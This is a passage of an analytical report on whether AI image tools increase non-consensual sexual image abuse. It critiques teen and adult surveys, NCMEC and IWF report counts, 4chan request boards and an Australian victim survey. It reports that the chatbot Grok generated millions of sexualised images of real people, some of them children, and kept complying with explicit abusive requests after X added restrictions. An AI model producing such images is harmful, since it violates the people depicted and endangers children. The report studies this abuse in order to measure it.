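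Common Sense Media's 8% figure also covers more than abuse. Its definition of AI-generated sexual content included fictional characters and people in revealing clothes, and the question did not mention consent. Among teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51% said it showed fictional people, 36% friends or peers, 27% current or former partners and 22% themselves. These answers describe content made by respondents "or others", so they cannot be used to calculate how many of the 8% had targeted a classmate.

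Another question in the same survey gave a much lower figure for creation. When Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers who had seen AI sexual content how they came across it, 3% chose "I made it myself". That is just over 1% of the full sample, compared with the 8% who said they had created some. Teenagers who make an image may not think of this as coming across it, but such a large difference makes the 8% figure less certain.

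Recruitment may have distorted the results further. All three organisations reached minors through parents or caregivers. Steel and Common Sense Media used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for rewards. Steel let parents read every question before deciding, and only 967 of 9,098 agreed. If the true rate were 55% among the children of parents who agreed and 5% among the rest, the overall rate would be about 10%. This selection could have biased the results in either direction, and the error could be very large.

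Other details raise doubts about who answered the survey. Of the 936 young people who agreed to take Steel's survey, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, although the panel company had chosen families with children of that age. Steel excluded them, but an adult or younger child who entered an eligible age would have stayed in the sample. Thirteen-year-olds reported about as much use as 17-year-olds. The 20% of participants who had a parent present answered much like those who were alone, though one would expect a parent's presence to discourage admissions.

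Steel's figures are even harder to reconcile with data on ordinary sexting. *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks* (Galoustian, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,466 American teenagers in which about one in four had ever sent a sexual image. In Steel's sample, 44% had shared an AI-made nude of themselves. It is unlikely that more teenagers had shared an AI-made nude than had sent any sexual image at all, so Steel's figures deserve little weight as estimates for American teenagers in general.

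Thorn's results look more plausible, but fewer teenagers said they knew a victim than its victimization rate would suggest. If 6% of teenagers were victims and they were spread evenly, someone with ten friends would have a 46% chance of having at least one victim among them (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Only 10% of teenagers said they knew a victim. Secrecy probably accounts for some of the difference, since 30.9% of the adult victims in Umbach, Henry and Beard's survey had told nobody. Victims also come in clusters, so many teenagers know several victims while most know none. Common Sense Media reports that boys at one New Jersey high school made fake images of more than 30 girls. The 6% figure may also be too high.

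Supreet Mann, who led Common Sense Media's research, thinks the 8% may be too low because teenagers are reluctant to admit such things. Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* reports that members of later focus groups, only ten people in total, said the survey's numbers matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low. Victim surveys miss fakes that the maker kept private, because people cannot report fakes they don't know about. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, a study of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, measures AI's share of the abuse that respondents knew about.

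### Careless answers

Some people who take online surveys click without reading, answer as a joke or pretend to be eligible. They hardly affect estimates of common behaviour, but they can outnumber the people who have done something rare. If t is the true rate, c is the share of respondents who answer at random and r is the chance that a random answer is a yes, the survey will show a rate of

p = (1 − c) × t + c × r

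Suppose 1% of people have made a fake sexual image, 3% of respondents answer at random, and half of the random answers are yes. Careful respondents add 0.97 percentage points to the survey's result and random ones add 1.5, for a total of about 2.5%. About 60% of the people who said yes have never made such an image. The table keeps the share of random answers at 3% and changes only the true rate.

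| True rate | Rate the survey shows | Share of yes answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 75% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 22% |
| 30% | 30.6% | 3% |

Random errors in survey answers about offending do not cancel out, because almost everyone's true answer is no. A mistaken yes from one of the many people who have not offended is far more likely than a mistaken no from one of the few who have.

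The format of a question affects how often random answers are counted as use. Steel offered five answers, from never to regularly, and four of them count as having done it at least once, so someone choosing at random would be counted as a user 80% of the time. Even so, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the 55.3%, because about 65% of participants would have to answer at random to raise a true rate of 10% that far.

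Umbach and colleagues' 2023 chain of questions gave better protection against careless answers. Someone clicking at random had to report experience of altered images, say that the material was a video and then choose "yes" from four options on the deepfake question. If they had a 50% chance of passing each of the first two steps, their chance of passing all three would be one in 16. If 3% of respondents answered this way, they would add only about 0.2 percentage points for each type of offence. Someone who ticked yes to everything would still pass. The chain also excluded real offenders who were unsure what kind of video they had used.

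Researchers usually add trick questions to catch inattentive respondents. Common Sense Media removed 136 people this way, about one for every ten who finished, and presumably missed some. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17, used attention checks and bot-detection software. Even so, 11% of children aged 9 to 12 said they had used a dating app. The changes the report lists since 2020 imply that the figure that year was about 21% for these children and 14% for teenagers. It is hard to believe that the younger children used dating apps more than teenagers did, although some do get onto adult apps.

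Careless answers can also create false patterns among offenders. In the three-country survey, people with a disability were more likely than others to report offending. The difference may be real, but if respondents reported disability in the survey itself, those who ticked boxes at random could have been counted as both disabled and offenders. That would produce some association even if the two were unrelated.

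Researchers can correct for false yes answers by asking about something impossible, such as using an app that doesn't exist. If 1.5% of respondents claim to have used it, roughly 1.5% probably also gave a false yes to the question about fake images, and researchers can subtract that share from the result. They can also ask about the offence twice in different words and count only people who answer consistently. This will miss a few real offenders, but for rare behaviour the gain in accuracy should usually outweigh that loss.

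### List experiments and randomised response

But some offenders will lie out of fear or shame, which lowers the estimate. Survey researchers have two well-known methods that let people answer truthfully without revealing to anyone whether they have offended.

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I bought a phone this year". The other sees the same four plus a fifth about making a fake sexual image of someone without that person's permission. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true for them. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.03, about 3% of people have made such an image, though nobody can tell which ones.

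This secrecy greatly reduces precision, because the estimate now includes the chance variation in the harmless answers. With 7,231 respondents and a true rate of 3.2%, a direct question has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points at the 95% level. If the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1, the margin for a list experiment is

1.96 × 2 ÷ √7,231 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

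The result could easily fall between −1% and 8%. Matching the precision of the direct question would take more than 900,000 people. Choosing harmless statements with more predictable answers would help, but if nearly everyone agrees with all four, most offenders would have to answer "five", which reveals the offence.

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides each answer behind a chance event. In a common version, the respondent rolls a die in private. He says yes if it shows one, says no if it shows six, and otherwise tells the truth. A yes may therefore mean only that he rolled a one. If λ is the share of people who say yes, the share who have committed the offence is

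π = (λ − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

With the same 7,231 people, the method's margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. This is much smaller than a list experiment's, but the method would still need about 11 times as many respondents to match the precision of a direct question. It also depends on respondents following the die roll. If the true rate is 1% and 5% of respondents refuse to say yes whatever they roll, the formula gives an impossible estimate of −0.3%.

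Neither the list experiment nor randomised response corrects for careless answers. In the list experiment, people who pick a number at random average 2 out of 4 in one group and 2.5 out of 5 in the other. This difference of 0.5 affects the estimate as if half of them were offenders. Random answers to a direct question or in randomised response have the same effect. With a true rate of 1% and 3% of people answering at random, all three methods would give about 2.5%.

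The methods are better for finding out whether direct questions miss most offenders than for tracking small yearly changes. A randomised-response survey of several thousand adults could distinguish a true rate of 10% from the 3.2% who admit the offence when asked directly, but it could not reliably detect a rise from 3.2% to 4%.

### Motives and targets

In the three-country survey, people who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Among creators, 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation and 12% wanted money, compared with 26% and 20% of sharers. The emphasis on curiosity and showing off matches the interviews by Flynn and colleagues, which had a much smaller sample.

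Public attitudes may make such motives easier to admit. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, also surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US. Respondents strongly condemned AI image abuse, but judged images made for personal use less harshly than images made to be shared. A man who made a fake for himself may therefore call it an experiment, or may not think the survey question applies to him.

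The percentages for motives are even less certain than the overall rate, because careless respondents answer the follow-up questions too. Suppose 60 of 100 self-reported offenders answered at random, and one in five of these ticked financial gain. Financial gain would then appear as a motive in 12% of cases, even if no real offender had acted for money. A small percentage for an unusual motive therefore means little without a test of how carefully people answered.

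The most common targets were current or former sexual partners. This is evidence against AI greatly increasing the incidence of abuse, since such offenders often have other means of abuse. Offenders' wish to experiment with the technology is evidence for a larger increase, because that motive depends on the tool. The two findings are compatible if, for example, someone curious about an app tries it on pictures he already has of his partner. Among teenagers, Common Sense Media found that peers and friends were targeted more often than partners, which suggests that adult findings may not apply in schools.

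Surveys and studies of online deepfakes differ on the sex of victims. People who had shared deepfakes reported images of men (56%) more often than images of women (41%). In the 2023 survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had created a deepfake video of them. Yet most sexual deepfakes that researchers find online show women. Umbach and colleagues suggest that extortion explains some of the difference, since extortionists often target men and may never publish the images. They also note that many of the women in online videos are performers and musicians, who rarely answer surveys. Careless answers would tend to even out the numbers of men and women but would not by themselves produce a male majority.

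Döring and Le point out that many cases have a second victim, the pornography performer whose body appears with someone else's face. Performers often have no way of knowing this has happened, so a survey of the public will almost never count them.

### Questions that would reveal uplift

Most of these surveys measure whether someone has ever offended, or has done so since turning 18, but estimating uplift requires knowing the order of events. Researchers would need to ask when a person first made, shared or threatened to share a fake, what tool they used, and whether they had already harassed someone or shared a real intimate image. Asking how many victims they had before and after they began using AI would show whether established offenders had become more active.

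It is just as important to ask about past attempts. If someone tried to edit a photograph by hand in 2018, gave up, and succeeded with an app in 2024, that is good evidence that skill had been the obstacle. It is evidence for a different effect of AI if he had never thought of making a fake until he saw an advertisement. The young creators in Thorn's survey said they found tools through app stores, search engines and social media, so surveys should also ask how people discovered the tool and what they were looking for at the time.

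The last question is what the person would have done without AI. Suppose a survey finds 200 genuine offenders who have used AI, and 80 of them had abused someone before they first used it. Of the other 120, 90 say they would have done nothing without AI, and 30 say they would have found another way. By their own account, then, AI caused 45% of the 200 to become offenders. The figure can't exceed 60%, because only 120 had no history of abuse before using AI. If half of the 90 are wrong about themselves, it falls to 22.5%. These percentages don't count any additional victims of the 80 established offenders.

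People's answers about what they would have done without AI are unreliable, especially when "I would never have done it otherwise" sounds like an excuse. Researchers could get better evidence by asking what people did the last time a tool refused a request, required payment or became unavailable. Those who edited a picture by hand or shared a real one had a substitute, and those who gave up probably did not. The survey should record separately anyone who switched to another AI tool.

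Sample size would be a serious constraint. At a rate of 3.2%, a survey of 7,231 adults yields about 230 people who report offending, some of them falsely. Even if every report were true, an estimate that AI had caused 45% of them to offend would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points, and estimates for separate countries or age groups would be much less precise. Surveying the same people repeatedly over several years would reduce reliance on memory and identify some offenders soon after they began.

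Surveys could also ask people who considered making a fake why they decided against it. If those who were tempted in 2018 mostly say it looked too difficult, while those tempted in 2026 mostly say it would have been wrong, the lower skill barrier has left conscience as the main restraint. If both groups mention conscience, difficulty probably didn't stop either of them.

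## What reports, platform data and forums show

Counts of reports and online posts don't depend on what people will admit in a survey, but they include only abuse that came to somebody's attention. Suppose a boy makes a fake sexual image of a classmate. It enters an official total only if she or someone else finds it, somebody reports it, and the organisation that receives the report classifies it as abuse involving AI. The count is therefore

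C = A × n × r × k

where A is the number of acts, n is the share that anyone notices, r is the share of those that someone reports, and k is the share of reports that the organisation classifies correctly. With invented figures, 10,000 acts produce a count of 100 if n is 20%, r is 10% and k is 50%. If publicity raises n to 30% and r to 20% the next year, the count triples to 300 without any additional abuse.

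Changes in reporting can be much larger than that. In 2023, American platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for child protection reports. A 2024 law made these reports mandatory, and in 2025 the platforms sent 105,877. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase to the law.

### The 1.5 million AI reports to NCMEC

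US companies must tell NCMEC's CyberTipline when they learn of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent nearly 21.2 million reports that year and the public sent about 170,000, including 5,700 directly from victims. Five companies accounted for more than three-quarters of all reports, so a change in one company's practice can alter the national total.

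The number of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The table shows the 2025 breakdown from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Most of the figures are minimums.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| A user altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | 145,000 |
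| A link to AI, with too little information to say what kind | 133,000 |
| A user trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |

In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Amazon's reports were about its training data rather than its users. The company had scanned the data it used to train its models and reported files that matched a database of known abuse images. Many of these files were not abuse images, because Amazon had set its scanner to accept weak matches. The public learned only in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about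 AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains why the reports were mistaken for a surge in such material. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for anything from a new fake to an old photograph in a training set.

Without Amazon's reports, the total is about 400,000, a figure that *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes to the research institute Childlight. The smaller categories in the table add up to only 330,000, and rounding may explain the gap. NCMEC also gives a narrower total of 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed AI-made CSAM, generated it or tried to. About four-fifths of these concern people altering files that were already CSAM. This further harms the child in the file, but it is a different offence from turning a classmate's holiday photograph into a nude.

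The 30,000 attempts to generate CSAM are closer to that case, but they are not a count of offenders or fakes, because one person may have prompted several reports and some attempts presumably failed. The uploaded file could also have been an ordinary photograph or an existing abuse image. The reports are not purely American either, since 77% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 involved users outside the US.

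Trends in these figures are even harder to interpret. In the first half of 2025, companies other than Amazon sent about 105,000 AI-related reports, 75,000 of them from OpenAI. If their full-year total was at least 330,000, they sent at least 225,000 in the second half, more than twice as many. Offending may have grown, but one or two large companies could have produced the same increase by starting to scan more of what users upload. Amazon's reports may also distort the 2024 total of 67,000, as they do the 2025 total. Its AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024, which would be nearly half the total if it ticked the AI box on all of them.

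Companies also fail to label many AI-generated files as such when they report them. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in files had labelled only about 11,000. Over roughly the same period, NCMEC learned of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM. Of NCMEC's figures, this is the most relevant to interpersonal abuse, because in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life. It is certainly far too low, since identifying a victim takes an investigation.

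### The Internet Watch Foundation's two counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes separate counts of AI material that its analysts find or the public reports, and of children who ask for help. The first count received news coverage in October 2026. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026) reports that analysts had assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

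Other years look better when compared with 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals for 2025 and for 2024 and 2025 combined, so most of the 2024 figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| AI-made CSAM that the IWF assessed | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |
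| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

Still images fell by a third in 2025. The IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, which is fewer than in all of 2024 but would be a rise if that pace continues for the full year. Depending on the unit counted, AI abuse material in 2025 shrank, barely grew, more than doubled or increased many times over. The IWF says that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look, and that they believe some producers moved from images to video when open video models appeared.

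Much of this material probably does not come from personally motivated offenders. IWF analysts describe workflows that can take months to master, which suggests that the producers are committed. The images from 2026 mostly showed girls aged seven to 13, while the school cases that reach the news usually involve teenagers. AI-made material was still a "comparatively small" proportion of what the analysts handled.

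The IWF's second count comes from Report Remove, a service it runs with the British helpline Childline for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) gives 397 reports in 2025 that included images the child believed someone had faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the images were illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports. Every report comes from someone who knows about the image and wants it removed, so these figures are better evidence of interpersonal abuse than counts made by searching the web for images.

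Reports of suspected fakes to Report Remove are arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but use of the service is also growing. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’ as charity* (2026) gives a total of 1,894 reports in 2025, up 66% in a year, so suspected fakes made up 21% of that total. If the service grew by another 66% in 2026, it would have received about 1,570 reports in the first half, and suspected fakes would make up about 27%. Most of the increase in reported fakes would then come from more children using the service, and the rest from a larger share of them reporting fakes.

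Two other features of the data limit what they show about AI. Children have been able to mark an image as faked only since 2025, and that category includes ordinary photo editing. The reports also combine sextortion by strangers with abuse by classmates, and a child threatened by an unknown account may not know which it is.

### Adults and the police

Only 4% of people who used the Revenge Porn Helpline, a service for adult victims in Britain, also reported to the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council release *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). If a campaign raised that share to 8%, police reports from helpline users would double even if offending stayed the same. A rise in police figures after a new law or a public scandal is therefore weak evidence that offending rose, especially since British police are now appealing for victims to come forward.

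The police chiefs' own survey suggests that police miss many cases. Of its 1,700 respondents, 5% had created a deepfake, and 34% of those had made a sexual one of somebody they knew. That is about 29 people, or 1.7% of the sample. Some of the people depicted may have consented, and careless answers can easily produce a figure of this size. But even if only a quarter of the 29 had abused someone, that would be about one person in 240, far more than the police could be dealing with if almost no victims report to them.

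### Grok and the three million images

Grok is the best-documented case of synthetic image abuse suddenly becoming easier. Its developer, xAI, added image editing in December 2025. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok then produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children.

The Center estimated this figure from a sample of about 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. It used software to identify the sexualised ones and applied their share, about 65%, to the total. A random sample of that size leaves very little sampling error. Consent is a larger source of uncertainty, because the Center did not examine the users' requests and so could not establish how many of the people shown had agreed to the picture or had asked for it themselves.

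In response, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Fontana and colleagues began collecting data five weeks later. X had refused their request for research access, so they set up ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. They collected just over 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image by Grok and 50,041 could still be examined. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these as abusive. One of the researchers checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

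A further 1,436 conversations had lost their images because either users or X had removed them. Abusive images are probably more likely than others to be removed, but even if all 1,436 conversations had been abusive, the rate would have been under 6%.

The Center's 65% and this 3% measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that X's restrictions eliminated almost all the abuse. The Center counted images that looked sexual, whatever the user had typed. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. The Center's method would presumably give more than 3% for the March conversations, and the stricter method would give less than 65% for the January images, but nobody knows how much of the gap would remain.

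The abusive share of requests can also stay the same while the number of abusive requests changes. Suppose that before a paywall, users make 100,000 picture requests a day and 3% are abusive, which is 3,000. If the paywall drives away 80% of users of every kind, the share is still 3%, but the number of abusive requests falls to 600. If it drives away mainly people with harmless requests, the share rises while the number falls. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before 9 January, and they state that they cannot tell whether abuse increased, decreased or stayed the same. They did find that it continued after both restrictions were in place, with abusive conversations throughout the five weeks.

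The episode is nevertheless some evidence for the opportunity argument. Nudification websites had been selling fakes for less than a dollar for at least 18 months, yet a huge number of sexualised images appeared within weeks of a popular platform adding a similar function. It is hard to believe that everyone who made them would otherwise have gone to a nudification website. But some might have, others were probably joining in a public craze, and a count of images doesn't measure how many people took part.

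Fontana and colleagues have better data on that last point. Their 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had asked Grok for a picture. Nine of these users accounted for a fifth of the cases, an average of about 34 each. Another 669 appeared only once, which is consistent with an easy tool attracting casual offenders. But the sample contains only a fraction of posts on X, so someone who made ten abusive requests could easily appear in it once.

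### 4chan's requesters and providers

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 discussion threads from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos. The total depends on several automatic classifiers. The researchers also counted all 8,203 videos as abusive after checking 200 and finding that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content.

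A few people made a large share of this material. Sixty-one named users who had each posted at least five items accounted for 4,981 items, or 20.7%. The most prolific posted 780 in 41 days, about 19 a day. Ten people made 13.5% of everything on the board. The true concentration could be higher, because 91% of posts were anonymous and a prolific maker may have posted without a name. According to the NPCC's release, a creator elsewhere had posted more than 1,800 videos.

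The five threads with the most requests all belonged to active providers, and requests peaked when the most prolific one opened a new thread. Cui and colleagues conclude that a visible provider drives demand. The timing fits, but it would also fit if people who already wanted a picture saved their requests for a thread where someone was likely to answer. In that case, the provider would be gathering abuse in one place rather than adding to it.

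Requests are more informative than images for estimating uplift among unskilled people. The board had 16,876 requests in 41 days, each from someone who had chosen a target and usually supplied a photograph, but who could not make the picture or preferred not to. A total of 24,105 images could come from a few dozen skilled people with time to spare, and it would rise if one of them used a faster computer.

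### Whether abuse has shifted to private people

Non-celebrities made up 4.7% of targets in earlier studies and 55.8% in the study by Cui and colleagues. This rise would fit an influx of personally motivated offenders, but switching the site studied from MrDeepFakes to 4chan would have raised the percentage steeply even if nobody's behaviour had changed. MrDeepFakes accepted only celebrities, so a figure of about 5% for that site would mostly reflect how well its moderators enforced the rule. 4chan has no such rule, and some providers there refuse requests for celebrities.

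Data from X and 4chan show how much the venue matters. The two studies covered overlapping weeks in early 2026, when users of both sites had access to much the same technology.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Private or non-celebrity share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, as cited by Cui and colleagues | Targets | 4.7% |
| Grok on X, February–March 2026 | People shown in abusive conversations | 22.7% |
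| 4chan, January–March 2026 | Fake images and videos | 55.8% |
| 4chan, January–March 2026 | Requests | 74.8% |

The share on 4chan was about two and a half times the share on X. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Fontana and colleagues put content creators in a separate category, while Cui and colleagues counted anyone with fewer than 10,000 followers as a non-celebrity. The rest presumably reflects who uses each site and why. Even on 4chan, the share depends on whether one counts what people asked for or what providers chose to make.

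These percentages are imprecise. Fontana and colleagues' model assigned the right public role to only 52% of the people in a test sample, and it most often confused private individuals with content creators and an "other" category. They regard 22.7% as conservative because the model put some private individuals in other categories. But it probably also labelled some content creators as private individuals, so the true share could be higher or lower. Cui and colleagues' classifier was right for 88% of 100 test images. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the true share on 4chan could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. They also counted items rather than people, so a woman who appears in 30 fakes is counted 30 times.

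Comparing videos with images within 4chan avoids the problem of venue. Videos need only one photograph of the target, while many celebrity images come from trained adapters, which need more. If needing fewer photographs exposes private people, they should appear more often in videos. Non-celebrities appeared in 60.3% of videos and 53.5% of images. This supports the mechanism that Cui and colleagues propose, but suggests an effect of several percentage points rather than 51.

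The board's history is also evidence against a sudden shift, since the people who once asked there for Photoshopped nudes probably did not want only celebrities. The archived requests from those years would show whether the targets have changed. If 70% of those requests already concerned girlfriends and coworkers, AI has changed how often requesters get what they ask for but hardly changed whom they target, whereas a figure of 20% would confirm the shift. Even without that data, it is safe to say that private people are now common targets and that earlier research paid them far too little attention.

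### Offenders, first offences and private images

Collections of posts are good evidence of which tools people used, because the files carry traces of the software. Using a commercial detector, Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of the 4chan videos to a single open model and 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to one family of open models. Restrictions like those X placed on Grok would not affect people who run such models on their own computers. The files also show roughly who the victims are and how much material a site carries from week to week.

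Reports, platform data and forums contain much less information about offenders. An anonymous post can't be linked to its author's earlier posts, and an account on X may be one of several that a person uses. No clearinghouse or forum records whether a person had abused anyone before, so researchers cannot identify first offences. A count of 839 users might include 50 or 800 people whom Grok had led to commit abuse for the first time.

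Better reporting forms would help. Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace its single checkbox with options that state what part AI played, and NCMEC has told her it is working on this as part of a multi-year project. NCMEC could also ask companies how many separate users were involved and whether the uploaded file was an ordinary photograph. Helplines could ask victims who they think made the image and whether that person had abused them before. However, any such change to the forms will make new totals hard to compare with earlier ones. NCMEC has already noted that Amazon and xAI began sending more useful reports in early 2026, so part of any change in this year's figures will come from better reporting by those companies.

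Reports, platform data and forums cannot capture a picture that stays on the phone where someone made it. Cui and colleagues note that their data exclude images from nudification services and private groups, and Fontana and colleagues could not observe private conversations with Grok. These hidden cases may well be the most common, since someone who is merely curious has little reason to post the result. They are also the cases that an easy tool is most likely to have added. The services' operators have records of uploads, payments and returning customers, but they have strong reasons not to share them.

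## Separating new abuse from abuse that would have happened anyway

Researchers cannot tell from a count of AI-involved cases how many of them replaced other abuse. They also need data on image abuse of every kind and an estimate of what the total would have been without AI.

### Bounds from an Australian survey

The most useful survey for this purpose is by Timothy Cubitt and colleagues, who worked with the child protection organisation ICMEC Australia to survey 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said that someone had shared sexual images of them online or by phone without their consent, and 26% of those victims said that at least one incident had involved AI. In 2021, Walsh, Mathews and colleagues asked another national sample the same question about image sharing and found a rate of 7.6% (*Prevalence and characteristics of online child sexual victimization*).

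AI was involved in a quarter of the cases, yet the overall rate was no higher than before. This looks like substitution, but simple arithmetic shows how much the figures leave open. AI-involved victims made up about 1.7% of all adolescents (26% of 6.4%), and the other victims made up 4.7%. If d is the share of the AI-involved victims whose images someone would have shared anyway, prevalence without AI would have been

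P₀ = 4.7% + d × 1.7%

The estimated uplift depends on d, the share of AI-involved victims who would have suffered abuse anyway. If d is 1, prevalence would still have been 6.4% without AI, so the uplift is zero. If d is 0.5, AI raised prevalence by about 15%. If d is 0, prevalence would have been 4.7% without AI, so AI raised it by about 35%. None of the survey's questions can be used to estimate d.

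The 35% estimate of the largest possible increase is uncertain because only about 120 respondents were victims of image sharing, and about 30 of them reported that AI was involved. The 95% confidence interval for AI's share is 17% to 35%, so the largest possible increase could be anywhere from 21% to 53%.

The survey also told respondents that AI could mean altering a voice or using a chatbot, so a case could count as AI-involved even if the image was real. The question covered any incident, and the median victim had suffered two. Suppose a girl's former partner shared a real photograph of her in 2023 and a classmate shared a fake in 2025. She counts as an AI-involved victim, although she would have been a victim without AI. In such cases, AI can raise the number of abusive acts (incidence) without raising the share of people who are victims (prevalence).

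Other errors run in the opposite direction. Cubitt and colleagues counted victims who did not know whether AI was involved as cases without it, so the true share involving AI is probably higher than 26%. The net effect of AI could also be below zero. If some people now make a fake for their own use instead of sharing a real photograph, AI has reduced the sharing of images.

### Why the 2021 comparison is weak

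The two surveys asked the same question but differed in most other respects.

| | 2021 (Walsh and colleagues) | 2026 (ICMEC Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,500 people aged 16–24 | 1,894 people aged 16–18 |
| Method | Telephone interviews, random dialling | Online panel with quotas |
| Image sharing, all | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Image sharing, girls | 10.9% | 7.5% |
| Image sharing, boys | 3.8% | 5.0% |
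| Sexual solicitation by an adult | 17.7% | 11.3% |

Sampling error alone could explain the fall in image sharing. The fall of 1.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the true change could range from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 0.3.

The change of survey method makes the comparison even harder. People usually admit more on a screen than to an interviewer, which should have raised the 2026 figure and hidden part of any real fall. Online panels also attract careless respondents. Cubitt and colleagues removed 16 people who failed their checks, but if ten others ticked yes to both questions without reading them, they would account for about a third of the AI-involved cases.

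The difference in age has the opposite effect. Most of the people Walsh and colleagues interviewed were over 18 and could report on a whole childhood, while many of the 2026 respondents still had a year or two left. Some of them will become victims before they turn 18, so the 2026 figure is too low for a fair comparison.

Both surveys also asked whether the abuse had *ever* happened. In the 2026 survey, the median age at the first incident was 14, and someone who was 18 that spring had turned 14 in about 2022, when making a convincing fake was much harder. AI therefore probably accounts for a larger share of recent incidents than of lifetime victims, and a question about the past year would have measured that recent share better.

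Like other victim surveys, this one misses fakes that stayed private. AI could have doubled the number of pupils who make fakes of classmates in private without changing the 6.4%. The survey's only hint about this is that 1.7% of respondents had used AI to generate pornographic content, but it did not establish how many had depicted a real person.

The table's figure for sexual solicitation by adults also casts doubt on the idea that nothing changed. Solicitation fell by 36%, far more than sampling error could explain, while image sharing fell by only 16%. AI played a part in just 8.6% of solicitation cases, so solicitation can serve as a rough comparison series. If the differences between the surveys had reduced both rates in the same proportion, image sharing would have fallen to about 4.9%. The actual rate was 6.4%, which is 32% higher and close to the top of the range for uplift.

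This calculation is fragile because its margin of error runs from almost no increase to an increase of about 70%, and because solicitation may have fallen for unrelated reasons. For example, Omegle, a chat site that 12.2% of victims named as a place where they had suffered abuse, closed in 2023. But the calculation shows that a flat or falling total is compatible with either a large uplift or none.

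The figures for boys and girls suggest the same conclusion, but the evidence is no stronger. Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls reported that AI was involved, and only the boys' overall rate rose. That pattern would fit additional abuse of boys, perhaps through sextortion with fake images. However, the boys' rise is within the margin of error, and careless answers could produce the same pattern. ICMEC Australia concludes that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys, but about 1.9% of all boys and 1.5% of all girls were victims of image sharing involving AI, a negligible difference in a survey of this size.

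Asking victims who was responsible would help more. In 2021, 23.4% of victims of image sharing named a current or former partner of their own age, and 48.8% named another adolescent they knew. Partners often have real photographs, so substitution would be more plausible if they were as common in AI-involved cases as in others. If most of those responsible were classmates, that would suggest new abuse.

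### Synthetic control and the closure of MrDeepFakes

Following the same websites week by week avoids having to compare different surveys. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did this for two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them on request. On 5 May, MrDeepFakes closed, saying that a service provider had withdrawn. The events were too close together for their effects to be separated, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated them as one. They examined 4chan's Adult Requests board and two large pornographic sites they call Website A and Website B.

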